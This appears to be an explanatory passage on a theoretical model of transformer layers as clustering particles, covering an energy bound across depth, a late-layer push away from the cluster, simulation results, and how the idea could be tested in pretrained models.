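The push comes late because attention undoes earlier pushes. Suppose attention at each layer removes 20% of any displacement from the cluster. After ten layers, $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, remains. A push in the last layer is therefore about nine times as effective as one ten layers earlier, with weights of the same size.

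Isobe and colleagues prove that the energy at depth $t$, in a network of total depth $T$, exceeds its minimum by at most

$$C\big(e^{-at} + e^{-a(T-t)}\big),$$

where $C$ and $a$ are positive constants. The bound is tiny in the middle and larger at both ends, so it permits a rise near the output but doesn't require one. A separate result gives a lower bound on the rise after one small step of training from the clustered state. It applies only if moving away from the cluster would lower the loss.

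In simulations with 64 particles in two dimensions, all three phases appeared in every run at the standard settings. Isobe and colleagues didn't test pretrained transformers. They note a resemblance to the late switch from English to the required language that Wendler and colleagues found in Llama 2, but don't claim their model explains it.

If real transformers behave this way, the energy would fall in early layers without necessarily lowering the prediction loss, then rise in late layers that do lower it. Testing this in a pretrained model requires measuring both quantities at every layer, using an energy that fits the model's own weights. With causal attention, no single energy for the whole sequence can fit exactly.
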